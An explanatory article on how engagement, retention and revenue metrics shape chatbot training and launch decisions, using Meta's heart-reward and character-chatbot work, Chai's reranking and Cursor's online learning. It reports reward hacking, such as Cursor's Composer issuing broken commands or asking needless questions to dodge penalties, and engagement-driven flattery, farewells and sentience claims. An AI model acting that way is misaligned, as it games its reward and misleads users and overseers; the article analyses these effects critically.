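# How business metrics and revenue models enter the training of chatbots

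## How a chatbot is trained, tested and paid for

A chatbot such as ChatGPT is a large language model with a chat window. The model is a program that has learned from a vast quantity of text to predict what comes next. The companies that run chatbots record which answers users like, whether users come back, whether they pay, and, now that some chatbots carry advertising, what advertisers spend to reach them. Companies collect these numbers to run their business, but they also retrain their models every few months, and a number that a company wants to raise can end up influencing how the model answers.

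Recommender systems, the programs that pick posts and videos for a social media feed, have learned from clicks, views and likes for years. Han, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, drew on that history when they trained a model for Meta's chatbot on its users' reactions. Because a chatbot writes its own answers instead of choosing among things people have already made, as a recommender does, training on reactions can change its tone and how readily it disagrees.

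### From text predictor to assistant

Training starts with pre-training, in which the model learns to predict the next fragment of text across a huge collection of documents. The result is a base model, which can only continue text. Given a question, it may well continue with more questions, because lists of questions are common in its data. According to *From Tokens To Agents* (2026), a guide for researchers, base models also reproduce whatever their data contains, including misinformation and abuse. Post-training covers all the later steps that turn the base model into an assistant.

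Post-training starts with supervised fine-tuning. Engineers collect prompts with good answers, which people or existing models have written, and adjust the model's weights (the billions of numbers that determine its output) until it answers in the same way. InstructGPT, the OpenAI model whose recipe became standard around the time ChatGPT appeared, used roughly 10,000 examples, according to Nathan Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. Tülu 3, an open model from 2024, used about a million.

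The next stage is reinforcement learning. The model writes answers to a prompt, a scoring procedure gives each one a score, called the reward signal, and an update makes high-scoring answers more likely and low-scoring ones less likely. A short program can check the answer to an arithmetic problem, but a letter of condolence has no answer key, so companies score it with a reward model, which is a second model that predicts how people would judge the answer.

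The usual way to build a reward model is to show people two answers to the same prompt and ask which is better. The reward model gives each answer a score r, and training adjusts the scores so that the formula

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B)))

matches the choices people made. Equal scores mean even odds. A lead of one point means that people should prefer A about 73% of the time, and a lead of two points about 88%. InstructGPT's reward model learned from comparisons on some 33,000 prompts. A reward model can also predict something other than a judge's choice. Han and colleagues trained one on a million answers from Meta's chatbot to estimate the chance that a user would tap a heart. Only about one answer in a thousand gets a heart, so they raised the share of such answers in the training data to a tenth.

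A predicted score is a proxy, a measurable quantity that stands in for what one wants, and a reward model is least reliable on answers unlike those it learned from. Engineers therefore add a brake. In Lambert's notation, training looks for the model π that maximizes

E[r(x, y)] − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref)

where the first term is the average reward over the model's answers y to prompts x, and the second measures how far the model has drifted from its starting point, π_ref. A large β holds the model close to where it began. A small one gives it more room to chase the reward.

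Companies rarely rely on a single reward. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) lists the signals used for ChatGPT, which cover whether answers are correct, helpful and safe, whether they fit the Model Spec (the company's published description of how its models should behave), and whether users like them. Each signal has a weight, and the weights strongly affect how the assistant behaves. Han and colleagues gave helpfulness a weight of 0.7 and safety 0.3, with a separate set of prompts for each. They then trained three candidates (versions that compete to be launched) that differed only in the weight on hearts, which was 0, 0.1 or 0.3.

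The simplest way to combine signals is to add them up, but then a high score on one can make up for a low score on another. *What Broke & Why* (2026) describes a model that was rewarded both for correct answers and for grounding, meaning backing its answers with evidence it had retrieved. The model earned grounding points even when its answer was wrong. *A Survey on RLOps for Large Language Models* (2026) gives the example of an alternative, Safe RLHF, which treats safety as a constraint instead of adding it to the sum, so that extra helpfulness cannot make up for harm beyond a set level.

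### What companies measure

Suppose a company runs a chatbot called Tansy, with a free version and a paid one. The table lists the main measures, with invented figures for Tansy.

| Term | Meaning | Tansy's figures |
|---|---|---|
| User signal | Any trace that users leave in the live product, such as a thumbs-up, a heart or a further message | Of 10,000 answers on Monday, 120 get a thumbs-up and 30 a thumbs-down |
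| Satisfaction rating | The share of ratings that are favorable | 120 of 150 ratings, or 80% |
| Engagement | How much people use the product, in messages, time or active days | The average user sends 40 messages a week |
| Retention | The share of users who are still active after a set period | Of 1,000 people who first use Tansy on March 1, 400 use it in the week that starts on March 31: 30-day retention is 40% |
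| Conversion | The share of users who take a paid step, such as subscribing or buying from an advertiser | 50 of 1,000 free users subscribe, or 5% |
| A/B test | An experiment that gives randomly chosen users different versions and compares the results | The old version keeps 20,000 of 50,000 users and the new one 20,500: a lift of 2.5% |

The satisfaction rating of 80% is based on the 150 answers out of 10,000 that users rated. Such sparse ratings are one reason companies also use signals that require no effort from the user. *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes how Meta trains the model behind its AI characters on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. Besides hearts and thumbs, Meta recorded whether the user sent another message within ten minutes.

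Definitions differ between companies and even between teams. Han and colleagues counted users as retained if they were active between days 8 and 14 after their first active day, a much easier condition to meet than Tansy's. Nie and colleagues split engagement into breadth and depth. Breadth is the share of periods in the test window in which a user was active, averaged over everyone in the group. Depth is average use among those who used the product at least once. Depth can rise while breadth falls, for example if a new version drives away people who send two messages a week but keeps those who send fifty.

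Because an A/B test assigns users at random, a change can be attributed to the new version and not, say, to the start of the school holidays. Nie and colleagues typically sent 10% of traffic to the new model and 10% to the current one, and compared them after a week. Chance alone would often produce Tansy's gap between 40% and 41% with 1,000 users in each group, but seldom with 50,000.

### Where the money comes from

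*A milestone in expanding access to AI* (OpenAI, 2026) lists the four main sources of income for a chatbot company. Subscribers pay a flat monthly fee, so the company earns more when they keep renewing. Developers who build on the model pay by usage, so income rises with volume. Enterprise contracts cover a firm's staff, so the person who signs is usually not the person who uses the chatbot. Advertisers pay to reach users, which makes users' attention and purchases valuable to the company.

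The four differ greatly in size. OpenAI's advertising had reached an annual rate of $1 billion by the end of August 2026. A month later the company's total income was running at $50 billion a year, according to its finance chief in Mint's *ChatGPT's free tier to stay, but OpenAI to push subscriptions, ads*, so advertising made up about 2% of the total. Yet most users bring in money through advertising or not at all. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Revenue Hits $10 Billion As Losses Mount* (2026), relaying a Wall Street Journal report on an investor presentation, puts paying ChatGPT customers at about 100 million, or 8.5% of weekly users.

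### Three routes from a metric to a model

A business metric can shape a model as a reward in training, as the score used to choose between candidate models, or as a condition for launch. Tansy's 30-day retention could be used in any of these ways.

**Reward.** The company labels each old answer 1 if the user was still active a month later and 0 if not, then trains a reward model to predict the label. The total reward gives this retention prediction a weight of 0.1, helpfulness 0.7 and safety 0.2. Suppose a user asks for an eight-week running plan. One answer gives the whole plan and scores 0.80 for helpfulness, 0.90 for safety and 0.40 for retention. Another gives only the first week, invites the user to come back for the next, and scores 0.75, 0.90 and 0.80. The weighted totals are 0.780 and 0.785, so training favors the incomplete plan. Without the retention term, the complete plan would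 score higher, 0.740 to 0.705. The difference in reward is small, but training favors the incomplete answer on every prompt where the same choice comes up.

Retention is hard to use as a reward. Standard post-training, as Lambert describes it, treats one prompt and one answer as a complete episode, but a user who returns on day 30 may have read two hundred answers, and no record shows which ones mattered. Han and colleagues report that very long-term signals such as retention can be much harder to model than hearts. They chose hearts partly because people who gave them on their first day were more likely to stay. A company that wants retention can therefore train on a signal that arrives sooner and tends to accompany it.

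**Selection.** Retention can influence which model users get even if Tansy's engineers leave it out of the reward. Suppose they train four candidates with different data and different weights, and give each to 50,000 randomly chosen users. The 30-day retention rates are 39.6%, 40.2%, 40.9% and 41.3%, and the company launches the candidate with the highest rate. If the engineers build the next four candidates from that model and choose in the same way, the effect accumulates. Selection is much less precise than a reward, because it makes one choice among four models, while training scores every answer.

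Its advantage is that it uses the real metric. Reinforcement learning needs a score for each answer, but engagement can only be measured from the behavior of many people over a week. Nie and colleagues trained on reward models, which estimate what people will find engaging, and then checked the result against live engagement in A/B tests. They went through fifteen versions between January 2024 and April 2025. Their one-week tests were too short to measure Tansy's 30-day retention. A company that selects by 30-day retention must either wait a month for each result or use a shorter measure instead.

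At launch, Tansy's managers set a rule that no candidate goes live if its 30-day retention is below 39%. Candidates at 39.1% and 45% both pass, and the rule gives no reason to prefer the second. Retention is then a guardrail metric, a number that must not get worse, and in most months it may not affect which candidates launch. If the rule were reworded so that every candidate had to beat the version before it, the standard would rise with each release, and the check would start to select for higher retention.

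Developers combine several kinds of evidence when deciding whether to launch a chatbot. OpenAI's account of its process in 2025 lists automated tests of skills such as mathematics and coding, hands-on trials by staff, safety evaluations that can block a release, and finally a small A/B test that measures thumbs ratings, side-by-side preferences and usage patterns. The same metric can also be used for both release decisions and training. Han and colleagues propose using their heart-predicting model to hold back releases, alongside checks of helpfulness, factuality and safety, and they also use it as a training reward. This weakens the model's value as a release check, because the candidate has already been trained to score well on it.

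### Watching a number and training on it

Companies with chatbots track user retention, but tracking it does not by itself change the model. In practice, a metric affects the model if a different value would have changed what was released. This is true of a metric used as a training reward, as a score for choosing between candidate models, or as a requirement that some candidate fails, but not of one that appears only in a presentation to investors.

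A product metric can later become a training reward, as happened with the thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings in ChatGPT. OpenAI had collected these ratings for a couple of years. The programmer Simon Willison (2025) was surprised to find that it had apparently first used them as a reward in the GPT-4o update of April 2025, which it withdrew within days because the model flattered users.

Late in 2026 OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, told staff that revenue would replace weekly active users as the company's main guiding metric. In Mint's account of the memo, he applied this to marketing, computing power and the order in which customers get new capabilities, and did not mention reward signals. Revenue here is a metric for managing the company, and the memo does not show that OpenAI trains on it. A management metric can still affect training indirectly. If Tansy's managers see retention fall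 after a release and ask the engineers for a warmer tone, retention has affected the next model without appearing in any reward or rule. Such requests naturally go to post-training, since it is the last stage before release and, as Lambert points out, the quickest and cheapest one at which to add something new.

Outsiders can see little of this. Lambert writes that people would need to understand character training, the part of post-training that gives a model its personality, to know how companies tune models for engagement, but that even in 2026 the public literature has barely explored it. Most of what outsiders know comes from papers by the companies' own engineers and from explanations that companies publish after something has gone wrong.

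## User ratings and behavior as training rewards

Meta has published an unusually complete account of training a chatbot on its users' reactions. Han and colleagues describe every step of their work on the Meta AI chatbot, from choosing a signal to running a live test with at least a million prompts for each version. They also report what went wrong, so readers can check their view that careful balancing against other rewards keeps such training under control.

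### Why hearts

Meta AI users can press and hold on an answer to react with a heart. Han and colleagues used this reaction as a training signal rather than a thumbs-up, the mood of the next message or a return visit the next day. They wanted a signal that was plentiful enough to train on, clearly positive or negative, and correlated with long-term satisfaction.

To check the last of these, they ran a logistic regression, which relates the odds of an outcome to several factors at once. The outcome was whether a new user was still active in the second week, and the odds are the probability of staying divided by the probability of leaving. Among users who wrote the same number of prompts and made the same number of images on their first day, a ten-percentage-point higher share of hearts was associated with 1.08 times the odds of staying. The same increase in thumbs-up ratings was associated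 with 1.05 times the odds, and in thumbs-down ratings with 0.93 times.

If 40% of a group of users stay, the odds of staying are 0.667. Multiplying by the ratio for hearts, 1.08, gives odds of 0.72, or 41.9% of users staying. The same calculation gives 41.2% for thumbs-up and 38.3% for thumbs-down. Hearts had the strongest positive link with retention, so Han and colleagues trained on them.

The regression does not show that getting users to give more hearts makes them stay. Enthusiastic new users may both give hearts and come back, and the two controls for first-day activity remove only part of that effect. Ten percentage points is also a very large change when only about one answer in a thousand gets a heart. The best heart-trained model later raised the rate by 28%, or 0.028 percentage points. Even if the regression described cause and effect and applied to the average user, a rise of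 that size would keep about five more users in every 100,000.

### A classifier for hearts

Each training example for the reward model contains up to ten turns of conversation, the user's latest message, the chatbot's answer and a label s, which is 1 if the user gave a heart and 0 if not. Han and colleagues took a version of Meta's Llama 3 with 8 billion weights and replaced its output layer, so that it produces one number p, the estimated chance of a heart. Training reduces the loss

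L = −[s · log p + (1 − s) · log(1 − p)]

which statisticians call binary cross-entropy. If the answer received a heart, only the first term counts. A prediction of p = 0.9 then costs 0.11 and a prediction of p = 0.1 costs 2.30, so confident mistakes are expensive. If there was no heart, the costs are the other way round.

Paired comparisons make it easy to see what the better answer did differently. Hearts come from separate conversations, so a heart may reflect the answer, something the chatbot wrote earlier or the user's good mood. To estimate how much accuracy is lost without pairs, Han and colleagues took a public set of paired judgments from Anthropic, discarded one answer from each pair at random and trained a classifier on the rest. It was about 3% less accurate at ranking pairs than the standard method, and the gap shrank as the data grew. But this was an easier problem than learning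 from hearts, since paid judges had produced the labels by comparing answers side by side, and their moods and earlier chats did not affect the labels.

On 5,000 later conversations, the heart model scored a random answer with a heart above a random answer without one 85% of the time. Its scores were only weakly correlated with answer length (0.10). Han and colleagues then scored the answers of ten chatbot versions to the same 10,000 prompts and compared each version's average score with the change in heart rate measured in earlier A/B tests. The correlation was 0.95.

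That is a very good result for a forecasting tool, but none of the ten versions had been trained on hearts, so the figure applies to the score before any model has learned to raise it. The answers that scored highest were warm and empathetic, and many were farewells. The heart model was poor at telling true answers from false ones, and Han and colleagues concluded that it was probably useful only for tone and style.

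### How the weights decide between two answers

Suppose a user of Tansy, the invented chatbot from the previous section, asks whether her poem is ready to enter in a competition. Answer A points out that the second verse loses its rhythm and suggests a fix. Answer B praises the poem and wishes her luck. The table applies Han and colleagues' weights, 0.7 for helpfulness and 0.3 for safety, to invented scores.

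| | Answer A (criticism) | Answer B (praise) |
|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness score | 0.80 | 0.72 |
| Safety score | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| Heart score | 0.10 | 0.40 |
| Total with a heart weight of 0 | 0.830 | 0.774 |
| Total with a heart weight of 0.1 | 0.840 | 0.814 |
| Total with a heart weight of 0.3 | 0.860 | 0.894 |

Without hearts, response A, the criticism, leads by 0.056. Response B, the praise, has a heart score 0.30 higher, so it overtakes A once the weight on hearts passes 0.056 / 0.30, or about 0.19. The criticism therefore still scores higher at a weight of 0.1, but at 0.3 the model learns to praise.

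A simple sum works this way, but Han and colleagues kept the prompts for each reward separate. They used instructions and reasoning problems for helpfulness, provocations for safety, and ordinary messages from live use for hearts. For each prompt, the model wrote four answers, the reward model for that set picked the best, and the update moved the chatbot toward it, with the usual penalty for drift. If the poem is among the heart prompts, the heart score alone picks the winner, so B wins at any weight above zero. The weight then determines how much that result affects the chatbot relative to training on the other two sets. The helpfulness reward never scores the praise for the poem and can limit it only indirectly, because all three sets of prompts train the same chatbot.

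### What happened with live users

Han and colleagues then compared their three candidates in an A/B test.

| | Weight 0 | Weight 0.1 | Weight 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hearts per million answers | 1,000 | 1,097 | 1,280 |
| Change in heart rate | | +9.7% | +28% |
| Average helpfulness score | 1.53 | 1.46 | 1.28 |
| Safety violations on test prompts | 11.4% | 12.8% | 12.7% |
| Refusals of harmless requests | 14.9% | 13.8% | 14.6% |
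| Answers containing "bye" | 0.72% | 2.0% | 2.8% |

The 28% rise is well supported, but the 9.7% rise is less certain because its 95% confidence interval runs from under 1% to nearly 19%. The true interval is probably wider, since the calculation treats every prompt as independent, while the test assigned users rather than individual prompts and one user can send many.

The chatbot became cheerier and used more exclamation marks, but its answers stayed about the same length. Hearts rose most in role-play, relationship support and companionship.

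The helpfulness score fell by about 4% with the smaller weight and 16% with the larger one. Those percentages are hard to interpret, because the score has no natural zero and only differences between answers matter. By the formula for paired judgments in the previous section, a gap of 0.07 points means a judge would prefer the original model's answer about 52% of the time, and a gap of 0.25 points about 56%. Most people would not notice such a difference in a single answer, though a company that serves millions of answers might care about it.

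Meta picked hearts partly because people who gave them tended to come back, but the best-known side effect of training on them was a chatbot that was quicker to end conversations. Users often give a heart at the end of a chat, and in the training data, messages with the word "bye" were twice as likely as the average message to get one. The candidate with the largest weight overused phrases such as "bye, sending love!" and repeatedly said goodbye when a user typed gibberish. In one high-scoring reply, the chatbot told a user who had just said hello that it had been nice chatting. Both heart-trained candidates asked about half as many follow-up questions as the original.

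Few people give a heart to a refusal, so the heart model sometimes scored refusals low even when refusing was right. Han and colleagues tried to remove such examples with a small safety classifier, but it made little difference, so they kept the data and relied on the safety reward to compensate. Safety violations still rose by more than a percentage point in both heart-trained candidates, although without margins of error it is hard to say how much of that is chance.

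### Is balancing enough?

Han and colleagues consider the weight of 0.1 a healthy balance. They report that trying several weights works in practice to keep training from pushing the heart reward too far. They concede that nobody has fully solved reward hacking, in which a model earns a high score by exploiting a flaw in the reward.

Han and colleagues' own figures make the balance look less healthy. They list the 0.1 candidate as free of visible reward hacking because it did not repeat its farewells, yet its use of "bye" had nearly tripled and its follow-up questions had halved. The side effect was already present at the smaller weight and grew with the larger one, so a company that tries several weights is choosing how much of it to accept. This side effect was easy to find by counting words. Answers that agree a little too readily can't be counted that way, and they admit that inspecting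 answers by hand does not scale.

For the repeated goodbyes, they suggest instead rewarding hearts only when the helpfulness score is high. With a floor of 0.75, the praise for the poem could not be the top-scoring answer at any weight. Both reward models would have to score the same answer, but the separate sets of prompts prevent this.

A second Meta team, Nie and colleagues, looked at the same question while developing the company's character chatbots and concluded that models of user signals were unsuitable as direct rewards in reinforcement learning. People rarely give a thumbs-up to a clarifying question but do give one to the final answer, so the reward favors a long answer over a question that might have improved it. They also tend to give a thumbs-up at the end of a conversation, where flattery is common. The team links this to the sycophancy that OpenAI had found in ChatGPT. The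 ratio of praise to complaint also varies by kind of conversation, with romantic role-play differing from others, so a reward model can base its score on the kind of conversation instead of the quality of the answer. The models also gave too much weight to the mood of earlier messages.

Giving the score a smaller weight fixes none of these problems, because the score itself is wrong and the weight only determines how fast training moves the model toward it. Nie and colleagues kept two of the signals, the thumbs-up and the continued conversation, as extra scores for choosing which answers to train on. The main score came from a model of trained annotators' preferences.

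The evidence for balancing is fairly narrow because it comes from a single round of training, in which a small weight on the heart model brought more hearts with modest measured harm. Han and colleagues did not test what happens when a company repeats the process and trains the next heart model on reactions to a chatbot that already says goodbye often.

### Turning retention into a score for one answer

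It is hard to trace a return visit to one answer, and rewarding retention directly would also take an enormous amount of data. If one answer in a user's first week raised the chance that she is still there a month later from 40% to 40.5%, that would be a large effect for a single answer. To have the usual 80% chance of detecting it at the 5% significance level, the company would need to show each version of the answer to about 150,000 users and wait a month, but a chatbot writes most of its answers once, for one person.

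The same ad reaches many people, so its click-through rate (the share of views that lead to a click) can be measured and used in training. *Improving Generative Ad Text on Facebook using Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes a language model trained to write ads with rewards derived from this rate. Although each rate came from thousands of views or more, the reward model picked the better of two new ads only about 57% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. Reinforcement learning reliably raised the predicted score, but after enough training steps the text became irrelevant or repetitive.

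Chai Research, which runs an app where people chat with characters that act as friends, mentors or fictional figures, tried quicker substitutes in 2023. In *Rewarding Chatbots for Real-World Engagement with Millions of Users*, Irvine, Boubert and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned GPT-J, an open model with 6 billion weights, on novels because ordinary dialogue data had made it bland. They did not change the chatbot's weights after that. For each message, the chatbot wrote four candidate answers, a small reward model scored them, and the user saw the highest-scoring one.

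The reward model's labels came from what users did after each answer. In the simplest scheme, an answer counted as engaging if the user sent at least K more messages, and as unengaging otherwise. With K = 1, the last answer in every conversation is labeled unengaging, even if the user left for an unrelated reason. K = 2 worked better, and higher values did not help. Another label was based on whether the user pressed the retry button to ask for a different answer. Irvine and colleagues also tried star ratings, but 84% of rated answers had the full four stars, and training the reward model to predict four-star ratings made conversations only about 1% longer, within the margin of error.

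The quick measure of success was mean conversation length, the average number of messages a user sends per session. Irvine and colleagues report gains of up to 70% over the same chatbot without a filter. The larger gains required a lot of data; for instance, a reward model trained on 12 million examples of continued conversations increased mean conversation length by 51%.

They also measured retention itself. They gave separate groups of new users different filters, or none, and followed them for 30 days.

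| What the reward model predicted | Conversation length | 30-day retention |
|---|---|---|
| The user continues the conversation | +23.6% | +12.1% |
| The user does not ask for a retry | +3.6% | +24.7% |
| Both | +16.8% | +30.3% |

These gains are relative, and the retention figures have a margin of about 4.5 percentage points. If 10 of every 100 new users would stay without a filter, about 13 would stay with the best one.

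The label that lengthened conversations most was the worst of the three for retention. Avoiding answers that people wanted to replace brought twice the retention gain, although it barely lengthened conversations. A team that looked only at the first day's results would have picked the wrong label. Han and colleagues based their choice of hearts on a correlation, and they report hearts, not return visits, from their live test, so they may have made the same mistake.

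The Chai results deserve some caution because the manuscript still has placeholders where some numbers should be, and the company sells the product it was testing. GPT-J was also far weaker than today's models. The filter could only choose among answers that the chatbot already wrote. Generating sixteen candidates instead of four made conversations 13.6% longer, but each candidate takes computing time, and an added delay of one second made conversations 3% shorter.

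### Accept and reject signals in coding tools

Programmers who use an AI assistant constantly judge its suggestions by keeping or ignoring them. Because they have to work with the code afterward, their judgments reflect quality better than a heart reaction does. In the past two years, several companies have trained models on these judgments.

The code editor Cursor has a feature called Tab, which predicts the programmer's next edit and offers it as a suggestion. Jain (2025), in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, explains the reward with a simplified example. An accepted suggestion earns 0.75, a rejected one costs 0.25, and showing nothing scores 0. If the chance of acceptance is p, the expected reward for showing a suggestion is

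0.75p − 0.25(1 − p) = p − 0.25

which is positive only when p is above 25%. A suggestion with a 40% chance earns 0.15 on average, and one with a 10% chance loses 0.15, so the model does best by staying silent in the second case. Cursor can move the threshold by changing the two numbers. The real reward also takes account of the size of the suggestion. Without something of the kind, a model could do well by offering only trivial completions.

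To train on this reward, Cursor uses the policy gradient, a formula for the direction in which to change the model's weights θ:

∇J(θ) = E[∇ log π(a | s, θ) · R(s, a)]

Here π is the probability that the model takes action a (shows a certain suggestion, or nothing) when the code is in state s, R is the reward, and J is the average reward. The update makes each action more likely in proportion to the reward it received. The formula only works with data from the current model, so after each update Cursor has to release the new version and collect new user reactions. In September 2025 that cycle took one and a half to two hours. The resulting model made 21% fewer suggestions than its predecessor, and users accepted them at a rate 28% higher. Programmers therefore accepted about as many suggestions as before (0.79 × 1.28 = 1.01) and had fewer bad ones to ignore.

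Cursor later applied the approach to Composer, its model for longer tasks, which edits files and runs commands. In March 2026, Jackson, Trapani and colleagues reported in *Improving Composer through real-time RL* that they could release a new version as often as every five hours, after automated tests for regressions. In A/B tests the model's edits stayed in the code 2.3% more often, and users sent 3.1% fewer dissatisfied follow-up messages.

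Jackson and colleagues also found two cases of reward hacking. When Composer issued an invalid tool command, the training system discarded the example, so the model learned to issue broken commands on tasks it was likely to fail to avoid a penalty. They fixed this by scoring broken commands as failures. In the other case, part of the reward depended on the model's edits. The model learned to ask clarifying questions when an edit was risky, because it could not be penalized for code it had not written. The rate of edits fell steeply until the team changed the reward.

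Both of Meta's papers also discuss clarifying questions. Rewards built on hearts and thumbs, which arrive at the end of a conversation, discouraged these questions. Cursor's reward, which depended on edits, encouraged too many questions, and neither company's rewards measured whether a question was worth asking.

Jackson and colleagues argue that reward hacking is easier to catch with real users than in a simulation, and that optimizing a reward that truly captures what users want produces a better model by definition. The second point is true, but such a reward is hard to design. The first depends on monitoring, since the team caught the fall in edits by tracking the right metric.

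Other companies have trained models on what programmers do without turning it into a score. JetBrains tuned its code completion models partly on feedback from real use, according to *Mellum* (2025), with a method that learns directly from pairs of better and worse answers. Tencent trained a completion model on the code that developers ended up with, as Dong, Liang and colleagues (2026) describe in *Echo*. The system notes the text before and after the cursor when it makes a suggestion, waits until the developer has moved on, and records the code now between those two pieces of text. A second language model trims this to the part that would have been useful at that moment, and the completion model learns to write it. The acceptance rate rose from 25.7% to 35.7%.

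A correction contains more information than a rating because it shows what the answer should have been. It also gives the model less to exploit, because the training target is a specific piece of code rather than a score. Dong and colleagues' method depends on users who are responsible for the result and will fix it if it is wrong. Developers routinely do this, but people who ask a chatbot for advice about a breakup don't send back a corrected version.

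## Choosing model versions by A/B test

Suppose Tansy's engineers reward only helpfulness and safety in training, but its managers launch whichever candidate had the highest 30-day retention in an A/B test. Retention still shapes the model, because picking the highest-scoring of several candidates is a mild form of optimization, and its strength is simple to calculate.

### How much the winner gains

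If the candidates' true retention rates follow a bell curve, about two thirds of them fall within one standard deviation of the mean. On average, the best of two candidates lies 0.56 standard deviations above the mean, the best of five 1.16 and the best of ten 1.54. *Test & Roll* (Feit and Berman, 2018) derives the figure for two candidates, which is exactly 1/√π. *Mean Width of a Regular Simplex* (2011) gives the expected gap between the highest and lowest of five draws as 2.325 standard deviations, and the best of the five lies on average half that distance above the mean.

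These figures assume that the test measures retention perfectly. In a real test the winner is partly the best candidate and partly the luckiest, and the expected gain shrinks to

gain = e · σ² / √(σ² + v)

where e is 0.56, 1.16 or 1.54, σ is the standard deviation of the true rates, and v is the variance of the measurement error. Feit and Berman's formula for two candidates has this form, and it extends to any number if each candidate gets equally many users. When the error varies as much as the true rates do, the gain from five candidates falls from 1.16 to 0.82 standard deviations.

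This is roughly Tansy's position. With 50,000 users per candidate and retention near 40%, chance alone moves each result by about 0.22 percentage points. If the true rates also differ by about 0.22 points, the winner of five will on average appear to lead the average candidate by 0.36 points, but its true lead will be 0.18. According to *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022), with this kind of noise the real share of a lead is Var(X) / (Var(X) + Var(Z)), where X is the true value and Z the error. In this example, the share is one half. Statisticians call the overstatement the winner's curse. *Breaking the Winner's Curse with Bayesian Hybrid Shrinkage* (2026) explains that it arises when a company uses the same experiment to choose a winner and to estimate how good it is.

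Testing more candidates has limited benefit because they have to share the users. If Tansy splits the same 250,000 users among ten candidates, the gain rises only from 0.82 to 0.89 standard deviations, and with twenty it falls to 0.84. *Optimizing Returns from Experimentation Programs* (2024) also finds that a company that can ship only one of its variants should test far fewer of them.

When tests are easy to run, developers can choose among more variants. On Chatbot Arena, a public site where people vote between two models' answers, some developers privately tested many variants and published only the best. In a simulation from *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025), testing 20 variants raised a developer's expected top score by about 50 points, without any improvement in the average variant.

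### Traits that come along with the metric

Choosing model versions by retention also changes any trait correlated with retention. Suppose flattery and retention have a correlation of 0.3 across candidates. Flattery then rises 0.3 times as much as retention, measured in standard deviations. With five candidates, if the measurement noise has the same variance as the true differences in retention, each release raises retention by about 0.82 standard deviations and flattery by about 0.25.

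Users may return to a more flattering candidate model because it is also clearer. The same training data may have made it clearer, friendlier and more flattering. Managers can only launch whole models, so they get the flattery along with the clarity.

Suppose 10% of Tansy's answers flatter the user and a new version comes out every two months. Each version is the winner among five candidates, whose rates of flattery vary around the previous winner's with a standard deviation of 2 percentage points.

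| | Start | After 1 release | After 6 releases | After 12 releases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30-day retention | 40.0% | 40.2% | 41.1% | 42.2% |
| Answers that flatter | 10.0% | 10.5% | 13.0% | 15.9% |

Flattery rises by more than half in two years, although nobody rewarded it or looked at it. The table shows averages. Flattery would go up in only about 60% of single releases, because candidates also differ by chance, so an engineer who inspected any one launch would have little reason to suspect a trend. Even after twelve releases, about one company in five would have a chatbot that flatters less than it did at the start.

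The correlation of 0.3 and its persistence over two years are assumptions. Some evidence links traits of this kind to heavier use. *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (2026) reports that conversations continued for more than twice as long on average after either the user or the chatbot expressed romantic interest. Messages in which the chatbot misrepresented itself as sentient also predicted longer conversations. People who are already absorbed in a chat may prompt such messages, so the figures don't show that romance keeps people talking. A selection rule based on use would favor these traits in either case, as long as the correlation also held between candidate models.

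### Fifteen generations of Meta's characters

Meta has described improving the model behind its AI characters with the explicit goal of increasing live engagement. Nie and colleagues compare this work to climbing a mountain when they can only sample its shape near where they stand.

Each cycle started with conversations from the version in use. Paid annotators ranked pairs of answers by how engaging they were, flagged needless refusals and stock phrases, and rewrote poor answers. Meta trained two preference models on the rankings. The first scored single answers and served as the reward in reinforcement learning. The second compared two answers. Meta checked new versions with both models, so that a version could not pass by exploiting the flaws of one.

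Meta also trained smaller models to predict five user signals. It kept only the two from the previous section, the further message and the thumbs-up, because their predictions were the most consistent and agreed well with the preference model. Meta used these predictions to help rank several answers to the same prompt, then trained the chatbot on the best-ranked answer if its score was high enough. Some of the ranked answers came from a version with 405 billion weights, which was too costly to run for the public.

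Meta tested the first seven versions mostly offline. Human judges preferred version 2 to OpenAI's GPT-4o in 38.5% of comparisons and version 7 in 46.2%. After the public launch in July 2024, eight more versions went through seven-day A/B tests against the version then in use. The table gives the lift in breadth, which covers everyone in the group, and in depth, which covers only people who used the characters at all, with 95% margins of error:

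| Version | Release | Breadth | Depth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | August 2024 | −0.4% (±1.3) | +3.5% (±4.4) |
| 9 | September 2024 | +1.7% (±1.0) | +1.4% (±4.5) |
| 10 | September 2024 | +2.1% (±1.2) | +3.8% (±3.5) |
| 11 | October 2024 | +4.5% (±1.0) | +18.2% (±2.5) |
| 12 | November 2024 | +0.1% (±0.4) | −2.9% (±2.7) |
| 13 | January 2025 | +2.1% (±0.6) | +19.4% (±2.3) |
| 14 | February 2025 | +8.8% (±2.4) | +11.2% (±3.9) |
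| 15 | March 2025 | +0.4% (±0.5) | +5.0% (±1.0) |

Nie and colleagues summarize this as seven of eight launches with a positive lift. Breadth and depth each rose in seven launches, but they rose together in six, and both rose by more than the margin of error in four. The largest gain in breadth was 8.8%, and the largest gain in depth was 19.4%, from a different version.

If all the lifts were real and lasting, they would multiply to about 21% more breadth and 74% more depth in eight months. The true figures are probably lower, because launch decisions and lift estimates came from the same kind of test, and a week-long test may end while a new version is still a novelty. Nie and colleagues also caution that model updates were not the only cause of the growth in engagement over the period. Some of the lift had little to do with conversation, since practically all of version 9's gain in breadth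 came from letting users ask for pictures.

Live depth fell with version 12, even though the preference model trained on live conversations favored its answers over the previous version's 70.7% of the time, far more often than usual. The preference model trained on internal conversations favored them only 43.7% of the time. Nie and colleagues concluded that training had exploited errors in the reward model, and they set a limit of 65% on such win rates, with 60% as the ideal. They write that later versions kept to this limit, but they report 68.1% for version 14, which had the largest gain in breadth, so the limit is at best a rough guide.

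The characters also broke their creators' instructions less often, with the rate falling from 26.6% of test answers in version 2 to 5.8% in version 8. The share of answers with a positive tone rose from 47% to 63% over the same versions. Version 7 scored 50.5% on a test of competition mathematics, against 68.0% for the Llama model that Meta started from. These figures don't show how much of each change came from choosing versions and how much from training them.

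A chatbot can pick up a style from earlier versions even if training doesn't reward it. Nie and colleagues removed all emojis from the text given to the reward model, so that it could not reward them. The average number of emojis per answer still rose from 0.2 to 0.48 in 120 training steps, because the chatbot imitated earlier messages in its training conversations, which came from chats with previous versions.

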